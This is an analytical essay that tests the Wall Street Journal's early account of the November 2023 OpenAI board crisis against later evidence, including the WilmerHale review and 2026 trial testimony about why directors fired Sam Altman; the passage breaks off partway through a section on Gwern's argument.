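# The Wall Street Journal's account of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis, tested against later evidence

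## The article and the five days it describes

On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, fired Sam Altman, its chief executive and one of its founders. By the following Wednesday Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. That month Keach Hagey, Deepa Seetharaman and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal published "Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Showdown at OpenAI" (the November article), an account of the firing and the struggle over his return. A law firm, several other reporters and the lawyers in a federal trial have since examined the same events, with access to documents and witnesses that nobody outside the company had in that first week. Their findings make it possible to check the November article.

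### Nonprofit control in 2023

Few companies of OpenAI's size allow a handful of people without shares to dismiss the chief executive without telling investors first. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms usually take seats on a startup's board along with their shares, which gives them a say in hiring and firing senior managers. OpenAI's founders deliberately chose a different structure.

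OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 they wanted billions of dollars for computing power, which donors were not going to supply, so they created a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit. According to OpenAI (2019), the nonprofit's board controlled the new company, and investors and employees could earn a return only up to a cap, which was 100 times their investment for the first round of investors. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

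OpenAI had warned investors of this. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the companies in OpenAI's structure, opens with a notice that the duty to the mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the company "may never make a profit." Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI on such terms and had no seat on the board. During the crisis, Fortune (2023) pointed out that the investors had little recourse against the directors, whom shareholders in an ordinary company could have voted out.

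The nonprofit's bylaws of January 2016 set the rules for removing a director. They are public because they accompany OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with the California attorney general. Under these bylaws, the directors were also the corporation's only "members", and only members could elect or remove directors. They could remove a director with or without cause, and could do so in writing, without a meeting or prior notice, if a majority signed.

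Ordinary board business was harder to do quietly. A special meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director by telephone or email, and a decision made without a meeting needed the written consent of every director, including Altman. But a majority could first remove Altman and any ally of his from the board by written consent, leaving only the signatories as directors. They could then dismiss him as chief executive by unanimous written consent, because the bylaws also allowed the board to remove any officer with or without cause.

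That is how the 2016 text would have worked, but OpenAI had changed at least part of it by 2023. The text limits the board to seven directors, and the company listed eight in March 2019. The majority rule seems to have stayed in place. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could fire the chief executive until October 2025, and that doing so has since required two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors. Shopifreaks is an e-commerce newsletter summarizing trial documents, so it is a rather thin source.

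Six people held these powers in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its chairman and president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre on security and emerging technology. The board was unusually small for a company reportedly worth $80 billion, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*.

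The board had nine directors at the start of the year, so a majority was five. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, stepped down in March to avoid conflicts with his firm's investments. Shivon Zilis, another investor, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, had also left by July, according to a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. That left six directors, and a majority became four. Altman and Brockman were never going to sign, so all four of the others had to.

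The board also had candidates for the empty seats. The directors had fought for more than a year over several matters, including the choice of replacements, according to a New York Times report that the software developer Simon Willison summarised on 22 November. Willison (2023), in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, gave that quarrel as the reason the board had shrunk to six. Two new directors would have raised the number of votes needed for a majority back to five.

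### From the signing to the deal

The sequence of events is mostly not in dispute.

- Thursday 16 November: Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed the document that recorded their decision.
- Friday 17 November: Around noon, Pacific time, the directors told Altman on a video call, then announced publicly that he had been "not consistently candid" with them and named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman but wanted to keep as president, resigned within hours.
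- Saturday 18 November: The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the cause was a "breakdown in communication" and not malfeasance. By evening, as Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, noted from other outlets' reports, the board had agreed in principle to resign and restore Altman, and had then wavered.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman came to the company's headquarters for talks, and executives including Murati pressed the board to reinstate them. The board hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as a second interim chief executive instead.
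- Monday 20 November: Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the employee letter, threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.
- Tuesday 21 November: At 10:03 p.m., Pacific time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.
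- Wednesday 22 November: Altman was chief executive again and Brockman president, neither of them with a seat on the board.

It was already Wednesday in New York when the announcement came, so some accounts date the deal to the 21st and others to the 22nd.

### The November article

In a post announcing the article, Seetharaman wrote of "tense negotiations ever since" the firing. The phrase most naturally describes talks that were still going on, which would mean the article first appeared before Tuesday night's announcement, but a reporter might have written the same thing just after the deal. When the reporters did their work matters more for judging the account than when the article appeared, and they must have done much of it in the days when nobody yet knew who would be running OpenAI.

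Hagey and colleagues relied on insiders because the official record at that point consisted of the board's short statement, a few leaked staff memos and the participants' online posts. Readers focused on the article's details about the directors' complaints against Altman and a remark by Toner about the company's mission. They also discussed effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Part of that movement works on catastrophic risks from AI. Readers had been waiting five days for any explanation. As late as 22 November, Willison called the rival New York Times report the first he had seen with even "a glimmer of an explanation".

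Reporters writing at the time could establish who had met whom, what each side had demanded, and what executives and investors were saying about the board. They could describe OpenAI's structure accurately from public documents. People who had attended a meeting two days earlier also remembered it better than they would when testifying in 2026.

Outsiders knew less about the reasons for the firing. That autumn, Sutskever had given the independent directors a long document of complaints and screenshots about Altman (the Sutskever memo), and much of the material had come from Murati. Neither the memo nor her part in it was public, and that weekend outsiders saw her only as an interim chief executive pressing for Altman's return. By Monday, the two executives who knew most about the case against Altman had both signed a letter demanding him back, while Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still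 bargaining over their own seats. Almost any insider who talked to a reporter that week had a stake in the outcome of the talks, which is a reason to trust the November article more on events than on motives.

### The evidence that came later

The first new evidence came from more journalism. In December 2023, Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post reported that warnings from senior employees had contributed to the firing, and Seetharaman and a Journal colleague interviewed Toner. The writer Gwern lists both pieces in a bibliography. Tiku's report again relied on people inside the company. Toner spoke on the record, but she had reason to defend a decision she had helped make.

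The law firm WilmerHale was the first outside party to see the documents. A special committee of OpenAI's board hired it after Altman's return. According to Fan and Nguyen, its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, far more than any reporter had. But the firm's client was the board that had taken Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's conclusions, in March 2024. No written report has come out, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers got from the documents to their findings.

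Toner gave a fuller explanation in an interview in May 2024, speaking for herself and not under oath. In March 2025 the Journal printed "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI", an extract from Hagey's book *The Optimist* (the 2025 excerpt). It is especially useful here because Hagey was one of the three original reporters and wrote it with sixteen more months of reporting, long after the talks had ended. The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026 that drew on a roughly seventy-page dossier of internal messages and documents about Altman, so it brought readers closer to the written complaints than the reporters of November 2023 could.

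The sworn testimony came from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, which concerned a different dispute. Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He gave it $38 million, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), or more than $44 million, according to Fan and Nguyen. He sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI and its leaders had abandoned the charitable mission he had funded. Altman answered in court that Musk had wanted control of the profit-making company, which the other founders were unwilling to give to any single person, and had later tried to kill OpenAI.

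The firing entered the case because Musk's lawyers could use it to address both whether the nonprofit really controlled the company and whether the jury should believe Altman. On the question of control, the complaint, which HackerNoon (2024) reprinted, alleges that Microsoft and Altman forced out a majority of the board and installed compliant allies. On cross-examination, Altman was first asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and he replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

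Fortune (2026) reported that jurors heard from both Toner and McCauley. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that Toner testified on 6 May, and Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Murati appeared the same week in a sworn video deposition. This testimony is the strongest evidence on several points because witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution and the other side's lawyers can question them. But the witnesses were relying on memory, in some cases two and a half years later, and the lawyers questioning them were serving clients. Their recollections deserve much more weight when a message or memo written in 2023 supports them.

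The verdict does not help with any of this. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, which ended what *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) described as a $150 billion case. A jury that rejects a claim for lateness does not have to decide whether the accusations in it are true, and this jury was not asked whether the four directors had been right to fire Altman.

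## Why the board fired Altman

By other outlets' accounts, the November article said that OpenAI's executives pressed the directors for examples of Altman's lack of candour and got none, and that prosecutors in Manhattan were also asking questions. Anyone reading that in the week of the firing could reasonably conclude that the board had no case, since directors who accuse a chief executive of dishonesty should be able to give an example. OpenAI's staff knew little more than the public, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reported that nearly all of them signed the employee letter without a clear explanation for the firing.

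Later evidence supports the article on the directors' refusal. Murati testified that she had pressed board members for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises the 2025 excerpt as saying that she and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing, resign or watch the executive team quit. The directors did issue a second statement that weekend, quoted in The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, but it made much the same accusation, blaming Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency.

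The questions from prosecutors and regulators are poor evidence of what the directors had against Altman. When a board publicly accuses its chief executive of a lack of candour, investigators have reason to ask whether he misled others too, whether or not he did. The Journal later reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, had subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023 while investigating whether the company had misled investors, according to Silicon UK's *US SEC Investigates If OpenAI Investors Were Misled*. But WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing, found that the directors had not acted out of concern about OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors.

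### The complaints

The directors did have examples. Most of those now public come from Hagey's 2025 excerpt. According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders for the excerpt.

The earliest dated example in the excerpt concerns the deployment safety board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review new models before release. In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one of them. This is a serious complaint because Altman made the claim directly to the directors, it concerned safety, and a written record could show whether it was true.

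Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. Summaries of the excerpt differ on how much he was to blame. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi, who thinks the firing was justified, writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* faults him only for failing to inform the board. If the milder version is right, Microsoft broke the rule, and the case against Altman depends on when he found out.

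The third complaint was about Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund. In the summer of 2023 a director learned by chance that the fund's profits were not going to OpenAI's investors. After months of trying to find out more, the board discovered that Altman personally owned the fund. He said that the arrangement was temporary, that he had made it for tax reasons and that he did not benefit from it. Even if this is true, it does not explain why the directors had to discover his ownership for themselves. The board needed to know what its members owned because OpenAI restricted its directors' financial stakes.

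The evidence is better for a complaint about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When she checked, the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, denied saying so. Murati had a Slack screenshot, and she later repeated the accusation under oath, answering "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Even thezvi considers skipping the review defensible for this model, and objects only to what Altman said about the lawyer.

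Toner gave another example in her May 2024 interview, saying that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" when OpenAI released it in November 2022. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, also quoted her explanation of why the board had waited so long to act. She said Altman could always give an innocent-sounding account of each incident, and the four directors stopped believing him only after years of such incidents.

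Toner gave a slightly different account of the ChatGPT release in her deposition. She said she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. The two accounts are compatible, and in neither did Altman tell her. Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She now works for Musk's Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

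The complaints about management came out sooner. On 8 December 2023 the Washington Post reported that a few senior leaders had gone to the board that autumn and accused Altman of being psychologically abusive, pitting employees against each other, and causing chaos and delays, according to Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior*. The Post's sources were two people familiar with the board's thinking, so this account of what executives had told the directors came from the directors' side.

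Bloomberg reported the same day that employees had approached the board warily because they feared what Altman would do if he found out. OpenAI answered that its senior leaders had unanimously asked for him to return, and said this showed he was an effective chief executive who was open to different views. The request is decent evidence that they preferred him to the alternative that week, but weaker evidence that he managed well, because people who feared him had good reason to join the request once his return looked likely. Toner made a similar argument in 2024, when Quartz quoted her as saying that staff had seen Altman retaliate against critics.

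Hagey's excerpt gives an example of what the executives meant. Murati complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. After she raised such problems with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that account is right, Altman was making it harder for the directors to learn about his management, so the executives' complaints also concerned his candour.

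### Murati and the Sutskever memo

Much of the evidence about management reached the directors through Murati. In September 2024, when she left OpenAI, Fortune (2024) cited a New York Times report that the board had acted partly on her criticism. The 2025 excerpt and Sutskever's deposition in Musk v. Altman on 1 October 2025 later showed the extent of her role.

According to the excerpt, Sutskever called Toner, which he rarely did, and suggested that she talk to Murati. Murati described her experiences with Altman, and Sutskever then told Toner about his own. Sutskever testified in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that after several such discussions one or all of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him whether he had screenshots. He assembled the Sutskever memo in response. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

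Sutskever wrote on the first page of his memo that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He thought the remedy should be "Termination". He sent the memo only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, in a self-deleting email, because he feared leaks and thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussions down.

Accounts of the memo's length differ. Musk's lawyer described it in the deposition as 52 pages, Sutskever agreed, and Republic World used the same figure in its trial coverage. The New Yorker wrote of about seventy pages of Slack messages and human resources documents, which Techzine calls "memos", in the plural. Sutskever testified that he had also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman. The New Yorker may have counted both, but no source confirms this. For the memo about Altman, 52 pages is the better figure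 because it describes a numbered court exhibit that Sutskever had in front of him.

How long Sutskever spent on it is similarly unclear. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told the jury he had gathered evidence for about a year. In his deposition, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because removing him had not been feasible until enough directors friendly to Altman left the board. He may have kept notes throughout, but the request for screenshots came late, and nothing in the deposition suggests that the independent directors had been investigating for a year.

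OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, exposed the memo's main weakness by asking Sutskever how he knew what he had written. For the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he had relied on Murati and never spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the deployment safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had also written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman used to run, for similar behaviour. He got that from Murati, who was repeating what Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told her, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not speak to Diane Yoon, whom the memo placed in the meetings between Altman and Murati. He said that it had not occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" Murati.

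In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to several named colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. By 2025 he saw secondhand knowledge as a reason to investigate further, though he denied having learned any facts that changed his view of the Turbo episode.

Sutskever also had a personal grievance. Altman had promised both him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research, and according to thezvi's summary of the excerpt, that was when Sutskever began looking to replace Altman. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had reduced Sutskever's responsibilities in October 2023. But he also had a financial interest in the company. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) notes that he held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time of the firing. When he testified in 2025, he still had a stake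 in the company and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. He therefore had little to gain from testifying that Altman lied, which makes his testimony more credible on what he himself saw and heard.

### Why the directors gave no examples

The 2025 excerpt gives the most direct explanation of the directors' silence, which is that they were partly protecting Murati. Almost any detailed example about management would have pointed to her, and they were counting on her to run the company. thezvi points out that this does not explain why they did not tell Murati herself their reasons when they asked her to take over.

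The directors may have assumed that Murati already knew. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo before sending it. He also testified at the trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman, according to Republic World. But Murati told the court that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She could have complained about him without wanting the board to fire him, and she may have been asking the directors for a justification that they could defend in front of the staff. It is still odd that the executives' demand for examples came partly from the person who had supplied so many of them.

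The negotiations over Altman's return gave the directors another reason to say little. Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying for Toner's removal. Bloomberg reported that the directors resisted because an apology for one incident could make it look like the only reason for the firing. Their concern was reasonable, since their case depended on many incidents taken together. But the same reasoning could rule out giving any example, and it left the public with none. By December the board was citing the independent investigation as its reason for not elaborating.

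### The testimony of 2026

The jury watched Murati, Toner and McCauley on video and heard Sutskever in person on 11 May. Much of this was already on the record, because partial transcripts of their depositions had been public since January 2026, as Heath reported.

Murati's central complaint was that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". She said he was sometimes deceptive with her, undermined her as technology chief and was "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government reported that the last remark was about Musk. This is probably an error, because Musk had left the board in 2018 and the rest of her testimony in the Khaleej Times report is about how Altman treated his executives.

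Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said the decision began with Sutskever's approach. A fuller quotation on Slashdot adds two more reasons: complaints from two members of Altman's inner management team, and what she called his manipulation of the board's processes.

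McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" and "repeated crisis events", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. She also testified that other people at the company were copying his dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) takes its headline from that part of her recorded testimony.

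These are not four independent confirmations, because on the management complaints they all rely heavily on Murati. Sutskever got most of his documents from her, and the directors got the memo from him. The complaints about the board's own dealings with Altman do not depend on her. Toner and McCauley knew firsthand that they had not heard about ChatGPT in advance and that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of the fund.

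Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about how much such conduct should matter. They asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely claimed that it needed none. He said a nonprofit board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he had not examined the facts himself. His testimony helps explain why the directors might have treated the incident as serious, but it doesn't establish that the incident happened.

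### Altman's defence and the WilmerHale review

Altman denied on the stand that he had been dishonest. When Musk's lawyer listed the four witnesses who had accused Altman of lying or misleading people, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. He would not concede that the old board had fired him for lying, and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He also denied that he had fostered a culture of lying, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

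That was close to what Lightcap had told staff the day after the firing. The defence is more plausible than it may sound, because Altman often kept several people's hopes alive at once, and two people he had encouraged could later compare notes and decide that he had lied to one of them. Sutskever gave an example in his deposition, saying that the "lying" in the Pachocki episode consisted of Altman telling the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run. Miscommunication is a much less convincing explanation for the Startup Fund, or for Altman telling the board that three enhancements had approval when only one did.

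WilmerHale's review helped Altman more than anything he said in court. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

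WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" leaves open whether the board had good reason to fire him. The bylaws did not require cause, so the board could fire him for almost any reason, though very few reasons would have obliged it to. A chief executive might mislead his board several times without the board being legally required to act. thezvi argues that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they are lying about what happened, but the finding also allows that they had real grounds to fire him and were free to keep him.

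WilmerHale also found that the board's public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales." This confirms that the directors fired Altman because they believed he had not been candid. It does not establish that they were right, and the summary has no finding on any of the specific complaints. The "breakdown in trust" it describes could have resulted from a dishonest chief executive or a suspicious board.

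A written report would help to settle this. Critics objected that none was released and that the review focused on Altman's removal rather than his wider conduct. According to the summary, WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times". The summary doesn't mention a written report, so there may not be one to release. A company facing lawsuits and a regulator's subpoena has ordinary legal reasons to keep its lawyers' findings private. But OpenAI also used the review to vouch for Altman in public, and that endorsement is weak evidence without the reasoning behind it.

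The limits of the summary became obvious in May 2024, after Toner accused Altman of "outright lying to the board". In a reply quoted by Windows Central, OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, expressed disappointment that she was revisiting the matter and cited the review's conclusion that the firing had not been about product safety, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. That conclusion does not contradict Toner, who had attributed the firing to Altman's dishonesty.

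### What the November article could have known

The November article was right that the directors would not give examples, but their refusal did not mean they had none. When the executives were demanding reasons, three of the four directors had already received 52 pages of them, compiled by the fourth.

The reporters also missed Murati's part in the case against Altman, which is the most likely explanation for the board's silence. The omission had more to do with who was willing to talk than with poor reporting. The directors were shielding Murati, she did not publicly identify herself as a source of the complaints, and Sutskever had changed sides by Monday. Nobody has established which of them, if any, spoke to the Journal that week, so it would be unfair to accuse any one of them of misleading it. But each of them could have corrected the impression that the board had no grounds for firing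 Altman, and none did so publicly.

Hagey later filled most of the gap in an interview with the podcast network TWiT, published as *The Optimist's Gambit*. She attributed the firing to a year-long struggle over who should sit on the board and to specific occasions when the directors felt Altman had misled them.

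## Whether the firing was about AI safety or effective altruism

In November 2023, most people explained the firing differently than Hagey later did. They knew that OpenAI's board existed to keep powerful AI safe and that Toner had ties to effective altruism. They had also read that she said OpenAI's collapse "would actually be consistent with the mission". From this they could easily conclude that the directors had tried to stop a technology that frightened them.

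### Toner's remark

Hagey presented the remark as Toner's answer to OpenAI's team, which makes it sound callous. People who stood to lose their jobs and shares were warning that the company could fall apart, and a director seemed to reply that she could accept that.

Toner described a different exchange when the Journal interviewed her in December 2023. Al-Sibai reports in *Ex-OpenAI Board Member Refuses to Say Why She Fired Sam Altman* that a lawyer for OpenAI had claimed it would be "illegal for us not to resign immediately". The lawyer argued that if the company fell apart, the directors would breach their fiduciary duties, their legal obligations to the organisation they served. Fortune reported that Toner called this an intimidation tactic. Read as a reply to that lawyer, her remark is a point about the law. The directors owed their first duty to the mission, so the company's failure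 would not by itself prove that they had breached it.

The two settings may have been the same meeting. The fullest account is a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 25 people, which also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. That Friday afternoon, the directors joined a call with about 15 executives, who had crowded into a conference room. They said Altman had lied to them but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Someone shouted, "This is a coup." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the board of violating its fiduciary responsibilities and said, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board’s mission."

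On this account, Toner was answering a legal argument as she spoke to the executives. Kwon had been the company's top lawyer, so he may be the lawyer she later complained about, but she did not name anyone. Fortune describes the lawyer's pressure as part of the backlash in which nearly all the staff threatened to quit, so it could have come in a separate conversation later that weekend.

One version also has "would actually be" where the other has "could be". Sutskever, who was still on the board's side that Friday, testified in 2025 that the executives had said losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and that this was inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner answered that it was consistent, and he thought she had put it "even more directly than that". His testimony is closer to the blunter version, but she did not say in either version that she wanted the company to fail.

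OpenAI's published charter supports her on the principle, because the commitments in it imply that the company's own survival is not the goal. OpenAI writes there that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It also promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. In the copy hosted by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a typical trigger for this promise is "a better-than-even chance" of success. OpenAI would also count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else succeed.

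The charter is less helpful for the situation the directors faced. They did not claim that a rival was close to success. By Monday the staff were threatening to go to Microsoft, which had shareholders and no such charter, so a collapse would probably have moved much of the research out of nonprofit control. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no. He had a great deal of money in OpenAI, but his application of the charter is still the more convincing one.

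The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended Toner's reasoning. He took her to mean that an OpenAI under Altman's unchecked control might be worse for the mission than no OpenAI. But he was appalled that she had said so to the executives. He thought the board should have told them that the company could carry on perfectly well without Altman.

Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, and letting its leaders take over. That would have been closer to what the charter describes. He opposed the idea and recalled Toner as the most supportive director. The Marketing AI Institute reported that he had identified her as suggesting the merger, and that she publicly disputed this. In the transcript, he said he did not know which side had approached the other. The talks ended quickly over practical obstacles. They are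 weak evidence of why the board fired Altman, since the directors had already chosen Murati to run the company.

### The October paper

Anthropic had come up a month earlier in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels and that was published by CSET, the Georgetown centre where she worked. The paper examined how policymakers can show their own intentions on AI and judge those of others. It discussed "costly signals", which are commitments that outsiders can believe because whoever makes them would lose a lot by breaking or faking them.

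The paper's examples included AI companies. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product. According to the paper, this had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur." Mowshowitz summarised the paper as crediting OpenAI for its safety measures and Anthropic for taking more of them. He considered the paper trivial, and so obscure that he could not remember whether he had seen it before the firing.

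Altman took it more seriously. The US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's data collection, and he called Toner to say that the paper "could cause problems." She answered that it was merely academic and offered to write an apology to the board, which he accepted. He then emailed OpenAI's executives to say that he had reprimanded her and that he and Toner disagreed about the damage. Al-Sibai quotes him as explaining that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

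This was a reasonable worry for a company under investigation. Sutskever shared it, although he was about to help fire Altman. He testified that he had found the paper strange and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI to publish. He discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point supported it. But the nonprofit's directors were there to judge whether OpenAI was developing AI safely, and a director who may never criticise the company in public is less useful for that. Mowshowitz thought even the reprimand was inconsistent with the mission.

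Altman's subsequent calls to other directors damaged him more. According to people with knowledge of the conversations, cited in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, he told the directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When they asked McCauley, she said that this was "absolutely false." OpenAI's spokesperson replied that her version "significantly differs from Sam’s recollection of these conversations". Time magazine similarly reported that Altman told one director that another wanted Toner removed immediately, but it named neither director.

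A false report of one director's opinion mattered so much because a single vote could decide whether Toner was removed. If the majority rule in the 2016 bylaws still applied, removing her took four of six votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have made three, assuming Brockman went along, so the fourth had to come from McCauley or D'Angelo. A director who believed that McCauley had already agreed would have thought Toner's removal almost certain. Without Toner, the three company insiders would have been a majority of the remaining five directors.

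Altman probably did misdescribe at least one director's position. His later offer to apologise suggests as much, and a person familiar with his side told the New Yorker that he admitted having been "ham-fisted". The same person denied that he had tried to manipulate the board. Toner has called it lying, and Hetzner quotes her as saying it happened while the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him." If so, the dispute over the paper strengthened an existing case for firing him.

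### Safety and effective altruism as explanations

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic gave the best-known account of the firing as a dispute over safety. Willison (2023), in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought their article strongly supported the theory that the firing resulted from deep disagreements inside the company between people who wanted to bring products to market quickly and people who wanted safety research and cautious progress.

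The disagreement over AI safety was real. Two people familiar with the directors' thinking told the New York Times that some of them worried that ChatGPT's success was at odds with creating safe AI. The same report describes Sutskever as afraid that AI could wipe out humanity. But most of the specific complaints it lists are about other things, such as the quarrel over the empty board seats. The directors also thought Altman was not telling them everything about an AI chip project he had discussed with investors in the Middle East in September. The general split over how fast to move had existed for years, so it does not explain why the board acted in November.

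The effective altruism explanation is narrower and has weaker support. Fortune reported that Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, wrote that the directors' "religion of ‘effective altruism’ and its misapplication" could have set back AI's benefits to the world. OpenAI's lawyer pursued a similar idea when she questioned Sutskever in 2025. She asked about Toner's connection with Open Philanthropy, a funder where Toner had worked, and then about Holden Karnofsky, who was associated with it. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who is at Anthropic with her brother Dario. The lawyer was implying that Toner had reasons to favour a competitor.

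The connections to effective altruism exist, but they concern one director, and firing Altman took four. The Times report names only Toner as part of that community. Sutskever disliked Toner's paper and opposed the proposed merger with Anthropic. D'Angelo stayed on the board after Altman returned, which would be strange if he had voted out of devotion to a cause that Altman threatened. Khosla's remark is better evidence of the investors' anger than of the directors' thinking.

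### Gwern's argument about the Slack discussion

The writer Gwern proposed a more specific role for effective altruism. Gwern quoted the Journal's report that OpenAI's leaders had become worried the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous adherent, had just been convicted of fraud. Two days before the firing, executives discussed the problem in a Slack channel that included Sutskever, and one of them wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence".

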